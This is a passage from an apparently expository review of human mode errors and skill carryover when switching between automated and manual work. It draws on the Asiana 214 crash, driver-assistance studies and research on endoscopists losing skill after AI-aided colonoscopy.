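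That was a typing error rather than a mode error, but according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, whose findings PRISM reprints, mixed-fleet flying appeared to make such errors harder to spot. Takeoff figures that are reasonable for one variant may be badly wrong for another, so pilots who fly several variants have less chance to develop a feel for what is normal. This would be a carryover effect of alternating between variants. The bureau noted that crews in earlier accidents had also missed implausible takeoff figures, and it blamed mixed-fleet flying only for making an existing weakness worse.

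### Asiana flight 214

The accident most often linked to a change of aircraft type happened at San Francisco on 6 July 2013. A Boeing 777 from Seoul came in too low and too slow and hit the seawall in front of the runway. Three of the 291 passengers died, and 49 people suffered serious injuries.

A trainee captain was flying, with an instructor as monitoring pilot. According to *Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014), which draws on the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, the trainee had 9,684 flying hours and had been an Airbus A320 captain since 2007, but had only 33.5 hours on the 777. The instructor had 3,208 hours on the 777 and was supervising a trainee for the first time.

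The radio beam that normally guides the descent was out of service, and the pilots were too high. The trainee set 3,000 feet in the altitude window in case they had to abandon the landing and climb. Less than a minute later, the trainee wanted to descend faster and, apparently forgetting the new setting, selected a mode called flight level change, which takes the aircraft to the altitude in the window. That altitude was now above them, so the autopilot raised the nose and the autothrottle pushed the thrust levers forward.

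To stop the climb, the trainee switched off the autopilot and pulled the levers back to idle. The autothrottle then entered a mode called HOLD, in which it leaves the levers wherever the pilot puts them and does not control the speed. The display highlighted the change for ten seconds, but neither pilot noticed it, nor did a third pilot who was observing.

The trainee later told investigators that the autothrottle was "always working". Rosenkrans (2015), in *Lasting Impact*, reports two mistaken expectations behind this remark, based on a presentation by NTSB investigators. The trainee expected the autothrottle to resume controlling speed after the manual override and, even if it didn't, to intervene before the aircraft became dangerously slow. The 777 did have an automatic feature to prevent dangerously low speed, but it did not operate in HOLD.

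For a while, the speed matched this belief. The aircraft passed 500 feet at exactly the target of 137 knots, but only because its speed was falling through that value. The idle engines were a sign of trouble, as was the descent rate of about 1,200 feet per minute, when about 700 would have been right. The instructor took about 17 seconds to notice the low speed, and the trainee took at least 24. When the instructor remarked "It's low", the trainee apparently took this to mean that the flight path was low and raised the nose, which slowed the aircraft further. By the time the instructor pushed the thrust levers forward, the aircraft could no longer climb away.

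An informal habit at the airline almost prevented the crash. On visual approaches, Asiana pilots would turn off both *flight directors*, which display steering guidance to each pilot, and then switch the monitoring pilot's on again. When the autopilot is off, having both flight directors off at the same time returns the autothrottle to its speed mode, which would have held 137 knots. On this approach, the two switches were never off at the same time. The 777 manuals did not mention this effect, according to NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a set of slides from the board's public meeting.

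This was a mode error. The pilot left the levers alone, which is right when the autothrottle controls the speed but wrong in HOLD, and the pilot's own account shows a false belief about what the automation was doing. The pilot was also relying on assistance that was absent, as with the missing thrust at Dubai. NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) listed as a contributing factor that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training described complex automation inadequately, which "increased the likelihood of mode error". The board called for a simpler design, better training and more manual flying by Asiana's pilots. It also raised the need for a low-speed alert suited to landing, since the existing one was meant for cruising flight.

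### How much did the Airbus background matter?

Of the possible links to the A320, the clearest concerns *trim*, an adjustment that saves the pilot from having to keep pulling or pushing on the controls. The A320 normally trims itself. On the 777, a pilot flying by hand has to do it, and once the aircraft is trimmed for a speed, the pilot can feel any loss of speed because the control column takes more force to hold back. The trainee did not trim below 170 knots, and so was already pulling with 15 or 20 pounds of force at the approach speed. A few more pounds as the aircraft slowed were hard to notice. William Bramble, an NTSB investigator, thought the failure to trim might have come from flying the Airbus, where the trainee had not trimmed by hand. But the NTSB also thought that more manual flying in the 777 would probably have improved the trainee's use of trim, so lack of practice is an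 alternative explanation.

The belief that the aircraft would protect its own speed could also have come from the A320, which in normal operation adds full thrust by itself when it gets too slow, except very close to the ground. But Airbus experience can't be the whole explanation, because investigators found similar misunderstandings among other Asiana pilots and instructors. At the board's meeting, covered in AIN's *Asiana 214*, board member Robert Sumwalt said other 777 operators had told him that their pilots did not understand HOLD well either. Investigator Roger Cox replied that Boeing had used the same logic on all its widebody aircraft since the 767 in the early 1980s. The instructor on flight 214 had moved from the 767 to the 777 without flying an Airbus in between, and he still missed the mode change and did not notice that the thrust levers were at idle.

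An Asiana ground instructor told investigators that the trainee had attended a class that covered the exceptions to the autothrottle's protection. If so, this was another case of inert knowledge.

The trainee had moved from the A320 to the 777 and was not alternating between them. The accident therefore shows what can go wrong soon after a conversion, when old habits are strong and the new aircraft is unfamiliar, but not whether alternating raises or lowers the risk. A pilot who still flew the A320 every week would keep its habits fresh, which should increase the risk. But that pilot would also get regular practice at telling the two aircraft apart, and the European limits would not have allowed alternating with so little experience of the 777.

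### Why similar cockpits can be harder to keep apart

The classic argument about transfer is that two systems interfere most when they present similar cues but require different responses. A familiar cue then triggers a habit that no longer fits, as in Norman's theory of action. If everything about a second aircraft looks different, little in it triggers the old routine, and the pilot knows there is something to learn. If both the cues and the right responses are the same, the old habit helps.

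Aviation Week's *The Challenges Of Staying Qualified In Two Aircraft* describes a group of pilots who routinely flew six Gulfstream business jets. On the standard display, a scale on the right shows whether the aircraft is above or below the *glideslope*, the radio beam that guides the descent. Five of the six jets had that scale on the left, and four of those five had a scale on the right that showed whether the aircraft was flying too fast or too slowly. Code7700, a website for pilots, illustrates the two displays side by side. A centred pointer on the right means "on the glideslope" in one aircraft and "at the right speed" in the other, and the speed pointer can remain in view even when the aircraft is receiving no glideslope signal.

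On 22 November 2004, a crew from this group was flying one of the jets to Houston in thick fog when it crashed short of the runway. The displays make a mix-up possible, but the accident does not establish that a mode error occurred. Both pilots died, so nobody can ask them what they thought they were seeing.

The other evidence contains similar pairs.

| Shared cue | Right in one setting | Right in the other | Evidence |
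|---|---|---|---|
| An engine fails during takeoff | One aircraft's procedure | A different procedure | Lyall and Wickens measured worse performance |
| The aircraft slows while the pilot flies by hand | Leave the trim to the computers (A320) | Trim by hand (777) | An investigator thought carryover possible at San Francisco |
| A button lies under the left thumb | Press it to talk on the radio (light aeroplane) | Leave it alone, because it is the starter (helicopter) | A pilot's anecdote in the forum thread *Switching cockpits* |
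| Something fails suddenly early in the takeoff run | Stop at once (engine failure) | Continue (burst tyre) | An instructor's recollection |

An instructor interviewed by Pennings and colleagues described the last pair, which is two emergencies rather than two aircraft. Pilots practise stopping within about a second of an engine failure until the response is automatic. The instructor said 90 percent of pilots also stopped when a tyre burst, although a burst tyre can weaken the brakes too much for the aircraft to stop before the end of the runway. The figure is not from a controlled study.

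Lyall and Wickens's results support part of the argument. Most habits carried over harmlessly between two similar aircraft, and problems arose where the same event required different steps. An older review by Annett and Sparrow, which Pennings and colleagues cite, likewise concluded that similar tasks mostly help each other, but that the harm can be serious when the differences involve crucial elements. Lyall and Wickens tested the argument only partially, because they looked where they expected interference and had no pair of very different aircraft for comparison. They therefore could not show that dissimilar aircraft cause less interference.

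Asiana 214 is a less clear case. Trim is a good example of a familiar situation that needs a new response, but pilots with other backgrounds also commonly misunderstood HOLD. A complicated design and poor explanations can therefore cause mode confusion even without the influence of a previous aircraft.

The FAA's policy of giving training credit only for related aircraft, which look most alike, can be consistent with this argument, because similar aircraft also have fewer differences, and airlines can harmonise the procedures for many of these or train pilots on the rest. A greater weakness is that the A-to-E levels grade how much a pilot has to learn, not how easily an old habit will intrude. At level A, EASA assumes that pilots will understand and comply once they have the information. It takes a minute to explain that a scale has moved from one side of a display to the other, but a pilot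 in fog may have to remember this while reading the scale out of habit. The FAA's realistic trial flights could expose such a problem if the scenarios include the moment when the two habits conflict.

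## Drivers whose assistance comes and goes

Pilots who change aircraft type normally know which aircraft they are in. Drivers get less notice of a change, because the assistance in a single car can start, weaken and stop several times on one trip, sometimes after just a touch on a pedal. On-road studies have examined whether drivers know what their car is doing at any given moment. A simulator experiment has examined how people drive after losing assistance they had become used to.

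### How the assistance starts, weakens and stops

*Level 2 driving automation* steers and controls speed together while the driver watches the road throughout, as the driver must. The level comes from a scale by SAE International, an engineering standards body, that runs from 0 (no automation) to 5 (the car drives itself under all conditions). Level 2 systems usually combine *adaptive cruise control*, which holds a set speed and slows down for a vehicle ahead, with *lane keeping*, which steers the car between the lane markings. Examples are Tesla's Autopilot, Ford's BlueCruise and General Motors' Super Cruise. At Level 3, the car does all the driving under certain conditions, and the driver may do something else but must take over when the car signals.

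The controls for switching assistance on and off differ from car to car. Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025), in *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, adapted a Volvo XC90 for a test in Gothenburg. A button on the steering wheel started Level 2, and pressing it again, braking, or holding down the accelerator for a while ended it. Banks, Eriksson and colleagues, in *Is partially automated driving, a bad idea?*, studied a Tesla Model S in which a small turn of the steering wheel switched Autopilot off. Steering did not switch off the Volvo's system, so a nudge of the wheel that ends assistance in one car may leave it running in another.

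These controls create modes in the strict sense. Pressing the brake in manual driving only slows the car, but in Level 2 it also ends the steering help, so a driver who brakes gently behind a lorry has to steer from then on. Assistance can also stop in part. When the Volvo could not detect the lane markings, it stopped steering but continued to control the speed. Because the car still slows down for traffic, its behaviour gives the driver little hint that the steering help has stopped.

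Cars are gaining more driving modes. Plum and Shi (2025), in *Raising Awareness for Confusion*, note that some Level 2 systems on sale let drivers take their hands off the wheel but still require them to watch the road, and that one car can offer both Level 2 and Level 3. The active mode therefore determines whether a driver may let go of the wheel or look away.

### Twelve drivers in a Tesla

Banks and colleagues filmed 12 people driving the Tesla for about 40 minutes each on public roads in Warwickshire, England. All 12 had used adaptive cruise control and lane keeping before. A safety driver sat beside them. The researchers explained the controls and reminded the drivers that they were responsible for the car in either mode.

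The researchers counted five mode confusions by four drivers in about eight hours of driving. According to their general description, the driver in each case thought Autopilot was on when it was off. One driver used the stalk that starts Autopilot and let go of the wheel, but Autopilot had not started. The driver saw the mistake on the display and took hold of the wheel again.

Another driver wanted to see whether Autopilot would take an exit by itself. The driver signalled, asked "will it do it?" and held both hands just off the wheel. A slight touch on the wheel then switched Autopilot off. The driver did not notice and kept both hands off the wheel while the car was in manual mode. When the car did not take the exit, the driver took the wheel and said, "Don't worry, I had a handle on it."

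Both cases are mode errors in which the driver relied on assistance that was off, and there is good evidence of mode confusion. Autopilot keeps steering when the driver lets go of the wheel, but in manual mode nobody is steering. Hardly anyone would knowingly leave a car unsteered on a public road, and the second driver's words also suggest a false belief about which mode the car was in.

A third episode that Banks and colleagues describe as mode confusion is less clearly an example of it. A driver started Autopilot and immediately let go of the wheel. After 60 seconds, the display showed a message to hold the wheel, and 15 seconds later a tone sounded. The driver seemed confused and took the wheel only after the safety driver intervened, 77 seconds after letting go. But Autopilot was on the whole time, as the driver presumably believed. The driver may have been right about the active mode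 but complacent, or may not have known what the tone meant.

The rate of five confusions in eight hours does not apply to ordinary driving. The recordings came from a study of how people hand over and take back control, so the drivers had to switch modes at set points, which created more opportunities for error. They were also new to the car, and its software was much older than current Tesla software. But they knew that cameras were recording them and had a safety driver beside them, which probably made them more careful.

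Banks and colleagues concluded that people are too poor at monitoring for long periods for Level 2 to work well. They recommended that drivers either keep control of the steering, the speed or both, or hand over everything to a car that needs no human backup. This would remove the mode in which drivers most easily misjudge their role. But a car that drives itself only on certain roads would have to hand control back where those roads end, so drivers would still alternate between driving and being driven.

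### Accidental switch-offs in Australia

Wilson and colleagues (2020) observed 21 drivers in a Level 2 car on a public highway in Australia. Many switched the automation off by accident because they had trouble with the physical controls. Some then believed it was still on, although they were now responsible for steering and speed.

The UK Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), a review of 59 studies, attributes these confusions largely to unclear signals from the car. But a clearer signal might not have been enough. In their account of Wilson's study, Kim and colleagues note that drivers missed an accidental switch-off even when a sound accompanied the change on the display. They often discovered the true mode from the car's speed instead, for example when the car did not slow down as expected.

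Woods and Sarter reported the same kind of late discovery among pilots. Late discovery is more dangerous in a car, because the vehicle ahead may be only a couple of seconds away when the expected braking doesn't happen. The accidental switch-offs occurred early in Wilson's trials, which suggests that drivers soon learn what the controls do. But drivers who rarely switch the assistance off by accident also get little practice at noticing when they have.

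### Three modes in one car

In a study by Kim and colleagues, 16 car commuters who regularly used adaptive cruise control drove a car with manual, Level 2 and Level 3 modes. A hidden driver in the back seat simulated the Level 3 automation, a method called *Wizard of Oz*. The participants drove for about 45 minutes on a city highway with a speed limit of up to 80 kilometres per hour, using one version of the display on the way out and another on the way back. They thought aloud while driving, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards.

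| What the researchers saw | Times | Drivers | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched Level 2 off by accident with a pedal | 6 | 3 | A mode error, followed by a period of mode confusion |
| Tried to start Level 3 where it was unavailable | 19 | 4 or 15 | Wrong knowledge of when Level 3 works |
| Took their hands off the wheel in Level 2, or held them just above it | 11 | 5 | Compatible with mode confusion, but also with other causes |
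| Kept their hands on the wheel in Level 3 | 12 | 3 | Compatible with mode confusion, but also with distrust |
| Did not know the mode after Level 3 ended | 3 | 3 | Mode confusion, in the drivers' own words |

For the attempts to start Level 3, the paper gives four drivers in its text and 15 in its table of results.

The accidental switch-offs fit the definition of a mode error well. The drivers pressed a pedal as they would in manual driving, without intending to end the assistance. They noticed only after some time that it was off, and did not understand why. "Maybe I am pressing something that it does not want me to," one of them said. The same drivers repeated the mistake, as one would expect if nothing in the car showed them that pressing the pedal had ended the assistance.

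The three confusions after Level 3 all happened the first time the car prompted the driver to take over. "I was not exactly clear on what kind of mode I was in," one driver said. Two of the three had been using Level 2 before Level 3 and expected to return to it, but the car switched to manual. A driver who expected Level 2 would wait for the car to steer and slow down, which it would not do in manual. The expectation was reasonable because many devices return to their previous state after an interruption. But in a separate survey that Kim and colleagues cite, drivers preferred going straight from Level 3 to manual, so a car that always returned to Level 2 would presumably surprise other people.

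Drivers who keep both hands on the wheel in Level 3 may not realise that the assistance is active. One driver who did this was still "trying to figure out the difference" between the two systems. Keeping both hands on the wheel was harmless in the test car. The same kind of error is clearer in a simulator experiment by Furukawa and colleagues (2003), summarised by Kim and colleagues. Some participants predicted that the car would not accelerate, even though adaptive cruise control was on. A driver who believes this could be startled when the car ahead turns off the road and their own car speeds up.

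Feldhütter, Segler and Bengler (2018) compared a stage in which people switched between Level 2 and Level 3 automation with a stage in which they had only Level 2. Kim and colleagues report that people were less aware of the mode and made more mode errors in the stage with switching. This supports the view that alternating itself causes problems, beyond any difficulty people have with Level 2 alone.

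### Why behaviour alone cannot prove confusion

Most of these studies infer what drivers believed from what they did. Plum and Shi, of Germany's Federal Highway and Transport Research Institute, argue that this inference is often too quick. They give the example of a driver who answers a text message while using Level 2. A camera would record the same thing whether the driver thought the car was in a mode that allows this or knew it wasn't allowed but cared more about the message, which would be deliberate misuse.

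A confused driver can also do the right thing, either by chance or because the car's design leads them to it. There are therefore four combinations of confused or not confused and right or wrong action, shown here for a Level 2 system that requires hands on the wheel.

| | Hands on the wheel | Hands off the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Driver knows the car is in Level 2 | Correct use | Misuse, testing the system, or habit |
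| Driver thinks the car is in Level 3 | Confusion that nobody sees | Mode error through mode confusion |

A researcher who counts every hands-off driver as confused therefore includes people from the upper right of the table and misses those in the lower left. Plum and Shi point out that each path to a behaviour has its own probability, which makes it possible to work out how strong the evidence is. Suppose a share c of drivers are confused about the mode, a share h of the confused drivers take their hands off, and a share k of the well-informed drivers do so anyway. The proportion of hands-off drivers who are really confused is then

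c × h ÷ (c × h + (1 − c) × k)

A behaviour is good evidence of confusion only if informed people hardly ever do it. In an invented example, 5 percent of drivers are confused, and 90 percent of those confused drivers let go of the wheel. If 20 percent of informed drivers also let go, only about 19 percent of the hands-off drivers are confused. If just 1 percent of informed drivers let go, about 83 percent of the hands-off drivers are confused.

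Hands-off driving in Level 2 does not meet that condition. In the Tesla study, 11 of the 12 drivers let go of the wheel for at least a minute while Autopilot was on, and together they triggered the message to hold the wheel 20 times. They can't nearly all have been confused about the mode every time. But almost no informed driver would let go of the wheel in manual mode, so the two clear Tesla cases are much stronger evidence than the 77-second episode.

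Kim and colleagues classified 26 observations from Gothenburg as mode confusion: 11 of hands off in Level 2, 12 of hands on in Level 3, and the three after a takeover. Only the last three are based directly on drivers saying that they did not know the mode. In two of the 11 hands-off cases, the drivers' hands hovered near the wheel, which suggests that they were testing what the car would do. The other nine drivers may have confused Level 2 with Level 3, misunderstood the instructions, or kept up a habit from Level 3 minutes earlier despite knowing that the mode had changed. Keeping up the habit would still be a mode error, but without mode confusion.

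Kim and colleagues discuss most of these explanations and say they use "mode confusion" broadly, to include uncertainty about the driver's role. So the criticism applies less to their observations than to readers who take 26 as a count of false beliefs. The true number could be three or more, and could include drivers who were confused but happened to hold the wheel correctly.

Plum and Shi know of no standard test of mode awareness in driving, and they recommend combining several measures. Mode awareness is hard to measure partly because a driver can know which mode is active without knowing what it requires. For example, a driver who thinks Level 2 never requires hands on the wheel can read the display correctly and still let go. A clearer indicator of the active mode would not help that driver, but an explanation of the mode might.

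### What drivers believe about their cars

Drivers report little trouble telling when the automation is on. When Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues, in *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars*, asked people who drove such cars whether they always knew, the average answer was 4.42 on a scale from 1 to 5. But this question is a poor test for mode confusion, because someone who wrongly thinks the automation is on feels just as sure as someone who is right. The pilots in Sarter and Woods's simulator study likewise had gaps in their knowledge that they did not know about.

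Questions with a right answer give a less comfortable picture. The Department for Transport's review describes several such studies.

| Study | What the researchers asked or tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Novakazi and colleagues (2020) | Understanding of Level 2 and Level 4, and of who is responsible in each | 10 percent of participants understood both |
| Cahour and colleagues (2021), simulator | Whether drivers knew that the system could switch itself off in situations it could not handle | 38 percent of those in a hands-on group did not |
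| Landry and colleagues (2022), 838 Volvo drivers | The meaning of the icons on the display | Many could not tell "available but not active" from "active but not currently intervening" |
| Zhang and colleagues (2024), owners and non-owners of Teslas | Whether drivers may take their hands off the wheel while Autopilot is on | About 20 percent wrongly thought so |

The drivers in Cahour's study saw or heard the indicator that the assistance had switched off, but they ignored it or mistook it for something else. Among the Volvo drivers, novices misread the icons more often than experienced users.

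All four results concern what drivers know, so they do not measure how often mode errors happen on the road. They do show that the conditions for such errors are common. They also suggest that some errors would remain even if drivers always looked at the display, because many would misread it or misunderstand what the mode requires.

Some drivers do not know which aids their car has. In *Do I have it?*, Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,487 American owners of cars from model year 2021 or later. According to a published catalogue, all the models included came with both adaptive cruise control and lane keeping as standard. Even so, 17.1 percent of the owners said their car lacked adaptive cruise control, and 29.4 percent said it lacked lane keeping. Owners who were right and confident often mentioned having used the system, clear feedback from the car, or an explanation from the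 dealer. Those who were wrong or unsure often said they lacked information or had never used the system.

This matters for people who drive more than one car. Drivers can adjust to a rental car without lane keeping only if they know that their own car has it. Because every car in the survey had both systems, the survey could identify owners who overlooked an aid, but not owners who thought they had an aid that was missing. The second mistake is more dangerous because it leads drivers to rely on assistance that isn't there. The survey also measured only belief. Owners who say their car has no lane keeping may never have turned it on, in which case the false belief doesn't affect how they drive.

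Experience does not reliably correct these beliefs. In two of the studies that the Department for Transport reviewed, owners of Level 2 cars knew no more about the systems than people who had never owned one. Other studies found that understanding improved with use, but that trust also grew, in some cases beyond what the system could do. A study of everyday driving by Dunn and colleagues (2021) found that drivers with experience of Level 2 were nearly twice as likely to do something else at the wheel while it was on as when they drove manually. This is evidence of automation complacency rather than mode error, because the drivers may have known exactly which mode was active.

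The review is a limited guide to current cars. It covers research based on data from 2017 onwards, and the systems have changed considerably since then. Only one of its 59 studies took place in the UK. The department also warns against applying the findings too readily to newer Level 2 systems that start manoeuvres, such as a lane change, without the driver's input. These systems bring cars closer to the cockpit automation that changed mode without a command, so drivers will have to keep track of the manoeuvres the car starts itself as well as what they have told it to do.

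### When lane keeping is withdrawn

The studies described so far concern drivers who did not know which mode was active or did not understand it. People may also drive differently after a period with assistance even when they know it is gone. Miller (2018) tested this in a driving simulator for a doctoral dissertation at the University of Washington, *Behavioral Adaptations of Drivers to Autonomous Systems*.

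Forty-eight people aged 26 to 54 each completed eight drives of about 20 minutes, spread over three days within a week. They followed another car along a two-lane country road at about 50 miles per hour. Thirty of them had lane keeping in drives 3 to 6, for about 80 minutes in total. It kept the car in the centre of the lane, so they controlled only the speed. The other 18, the control group, steered for themselves throughout. In drives 2 to 7, everyone also did tasks on a touchscreen, such as finding a song or setting the temperature.

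Miller measured how much the car wandered from side to side, using the standard deviation of its position in the lane. The main comparison is between the two groups' changes since their first drive. By this measure, the lane-keeping group's position varied about 45 percent more than the control group's in drive 7, the first drive without the system, and about 20 percent more in drive 8. The drive 7 result is statistically strong, but the drive 8 result only just passes the usual threshold (p = 0.043).

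Miller's model also gives the change within each group since its first drive, which helps to explain where these gaps come from.

| Change in side-to-side variation since drive 1 | Drive 2: before lane keeping, with touchscreen tasks | Drive 7: after lane keeping, with touchscreen tasks | Drive 8: after lane keeping, no tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | +25% | +13% | −13% |
| Lane-keeping group | +41% | +63% | +4% |

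Drive 7 is best compared with drive 2, because both included the touchscreen tasks. Between these two drives, the lane-keeping group's steering became about 16 percent less steady, while the control group's became about 9 percent steadier. The gap between the groups therefore came partly from the lane-keeping group getting worse and partly from its missing the improvement that the control group made. By drive 8, the lane-keeping group steered almost as steadily as on its first drive, and most of the remaining gap came from the control group's improvement.

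This suggests that some of the effect came from a difference in practice. The control group spent 80 more minutes steering the simulator, which does not feel quite like a real car, while the lane-keeping group let the system steer. Missing this practice is different from losing the ability to steer a car, which experienced drivers are unlikely to lose in 80 minutes. But lack of practice alone does not easily explain why the lane-keeping group did worse in drive 7 than in drive 2.

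Another possible explanation is that the drivers looked away from the road for longer. In the lane-keeping group, the average glance at the touchscreen lasted 1.54 seconds in drive 2 and 1.90 seconds in drive 7. The share of glances that Miller classed as long rose from about 22 to 36 percent. Neither figure changed in the control group. A long glance has little effect on lane position while the system is steering, but it lets the car drift when the driver has to steer. The drivers had apparently kept a habit that suited the assisted mode.

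That fits a mode error caused by habit, although the experiment does not prove it. Miller did not measure what drivers believed about the mode. Mode confusion is unlikely, because drivers on a curved road would have noticed within seconds that the car now needed steering. More likely, they knew they had to steer but still looked away for as long as they had learned to. The long glances can't fully explain the gap in steering, because some of it remained in drive 8, which had no touchscreen task.

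The lane-keeping group also left itself less time to react to the car ahead. *Time to collision* is the time until two vehicles would hit each other if both kept their current speed. When the touchscreen tasks began in drive 2, both groups became more cautious and increased this time by about three-quarters. In drive 7, the control group still allowed about 54 percent more time than in its first, undistracted drive, but the lane-keeping group allowed only 1 percent more.

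This is a carryover effect, but it does not fit the definition of a mode error well. The system never controlled speed or distance, so following closely would have been wrong even with lane keeping on. Steering assistance may have made the whole task feel safer, and that feeling may have lasted after the assistance ended. In drive 8, the difference between the groups was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance.

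Finally, driving without the system seemed to demand more effort. A small motor taped to each participant's neck vibrated every few seconds, and the participant had to press a button in response. After allowing for the control group's changes, the lane-keeping group took about 47 milliseconds longer to respond in drive 7 than in drive 2 and missed about 27 percent more of the vibrations. These figures are averages over a whole drive, so they are unlikely to reflect only the brief drop in performance seen after a switch in laboratory tasks.

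The steering effect was small in practice. On straight stretches, the standard deviation of lane position rose by about three inches between drives 2 and 7 for people who had used lane keeping, and the simulated car had about three feet to spare on each side of its lane. Wandering from side to side does not accumulate, although Miller suggests that the extra deviation could add up to as much as five feet over half an hour. The longer glances and the loss of caution when following another car may matter more for safety, because they leave less time to react if the car ahead brakes suddenly.

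Drivers who reported the most trust in lane keeping showed the largest declines in their driving without it, but they also tended to have riskier driving habits. Trust may have led them to rely on the system more, or a carefree attitude may have caused both the trust and the worse driving.

Drive 7 began about ten minutes after drive 6, on the same day, so it tested people when the assisted routine was fresh. Reason's observation about recent habits would predict the most trouble then, and the gap in steering was larger in drive 7 than in drive 8. But drive 8 also had no touchscreen tasks, so the smaller gap may have come from the easier drive as much as from the fading of a habit. The drivers also lost lane-keeping assistance only once. Someone who drives a second car without it every weekend might get better at readjusting, or might still take the long glances each time.

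## Colonoscopy on days with AI and days without it

Unlike Miller's drivers, doctors in some hospitals repeatedly lose and regain an AI aid from one working day or room to the next, and their records include how much they found each time. This makes colonoscopy one of the few fields with real-world results from people who alternate between working with modern AI and without it. However, these results don't include what the doctors believed about the aid.

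### What the doctor looks for and what the software adds

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a flexible tube with a camera through the large bowel, then slowly draws it back while inspecting the lining on a screen. The time spent drawing it back is the *withdrawal time*. The doctor is mainly looking for *adenomas*, benign growths that can turn into cancer and that the doctor can usually remove during the procedure. A *polyp* is any growth on the lining, including an adenoma.

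The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Hospitals use it to measure quality because patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. The rate also depends on the patients' sex and age, since adenomas are more common in men and in older people.

A single colonoscopy misses about 26 percent of adenomas, according to *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025). Some never come into the camera's view, while others appear on the screen but the doctor doesn't recognise them. Computer-aided detection (CADe) helps directly only with those that appear on the screen. The software analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that resembles a polyp, and some systems also make a sound. It sometimes marks normal lining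 too, so the doctor has to judge each box. When it marks nothing, the screen looks the same as it does with the software off.

### Four centres in Poland

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced CADe between 25 November and 14 December 2021. The centres were taking part in a randomised trial of AI in cancer screening. The software came on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others. The same schedule applied to patients who came for other reasons, such as symptoms or a follow-up, and the study is about these patients.

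The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average. The researchers compared examinations from about three months before the software arrived with those from about three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the software arrived so the doctors could get used to it.

| Examinations | Number | With at least one adenoma | Detection rate |
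|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, with the software off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with the software on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 percent lower than before (odds ratio 0.69, interval 0.53 to 0.89). The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, and the doctors found six cancers before and eight afterwards. But both are too rare for a study of this size to detect a moderate change.

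Detection by the five female endoscopists fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent. Detection by the 14 men fell from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, a change that could easily be chance. The five women therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the missing detections. The two centres with the highest rates at the start also had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which an unusually good period is followed by a more ordinary one.

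### What else changed that winter

Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. This freed appointments for patients on the waiting list, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Most of the second period came after the suspension, because the software had arrived only weeks earlier and the study excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre. The software and the heavier workload therefore came at almost the same time, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects.

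The mix of patients also changed. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, which should lower detection, and the share of men rose from 38.0 to 45.4 percent, which should raise it. The researchers adjusted for both, but the reason for the examination was unknown for 37 percent of patients, and people from a waiting list may differ in unrecorded ways.

The study also had no data on withdrawal times, meaning how long doctors took to draw the camera back out. A busier doctor may do this faster and find less, with or without AI. The doctors couldn't be blinded because they could see whether the software was on, so their opinions of the trial could have affected how carefully they looked. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a critical review of the study, considers differences between the two groups of patients a major concern. She also points out that detection was below the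 American target of 35 percent even before the software arrived, so the result may not apply to doctors whose detection rates start higher.

The rate on days with AI also gives reason to doubt that the doctors' only problem was relying on boxes that weren't there. That alone should have lowered detection on days without AI and raised it on the others. An earlier trial of the same software had found a relative increase of about 20 percent, which would have raised the Polish rate from 28.4 to about 34 percent. The rate on days with AI was 25.3 percent, slightly below the old unaided rate, although that difference was not statistically significant. A cause that lowered detection on both kinds of day fits the figures better. It could have been a different mix of patients, less time for each one, or a general decline in the doctors' own searching that the boxes only partly made up for. In the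 second period, the rates on days with and without AI differed by only three points, which could be chance.

### Taking the aid away in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics. Each doctor worked first without CADe, then with it, and then without it again, aiming for at least 100 examinations in each phase. The analysis covers 5,013 examinations between November 2021 and June 2025.

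The study measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp that looked 5 millimetres or larger, rather than the adenoma detection rate.

| Endoscopists | Before CADe | With CADe | After CADe | Odds ratio, after against before (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% of 678 | 39.5% of 651 | 36.3% of 476 | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |
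| 6 experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% of 1,075 | 26.7% of 1,088 | 27.2% of 1,045 | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |

Only the inexperienced doctors found more with CADe. After CADe was removed, neither group's rate differed significantly from its initial rate. Six of the 13 doctors had a lower rate than at first, five had a higher one and two had about the same.

The Norwegian study's polyp measure needs no laboratory result, but it depends on doctors' estimates of size, which differ considerably from one doctor to another. It also leaves out the smallest polyps, which are the ones CADe mainly helps to find. The Polish study counted adenomas of any size. If doctors who are used to CADe mostly miss very small adenomas when working without it, the Norwegian measure might not show a loss that the Polish one would.

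The study was also too small to rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the lower end of the interval corresponds to a fall from 28.3 to about 23 percent, close to the Polish result. Pedersen and colleagues calculated that they needed 688 examinations per phase in each group to detect a change from 30 to 35 percent, but the usual formula for comparing two percentages gives about 1,370. Three of the inexperienced doctors did only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the last phase.

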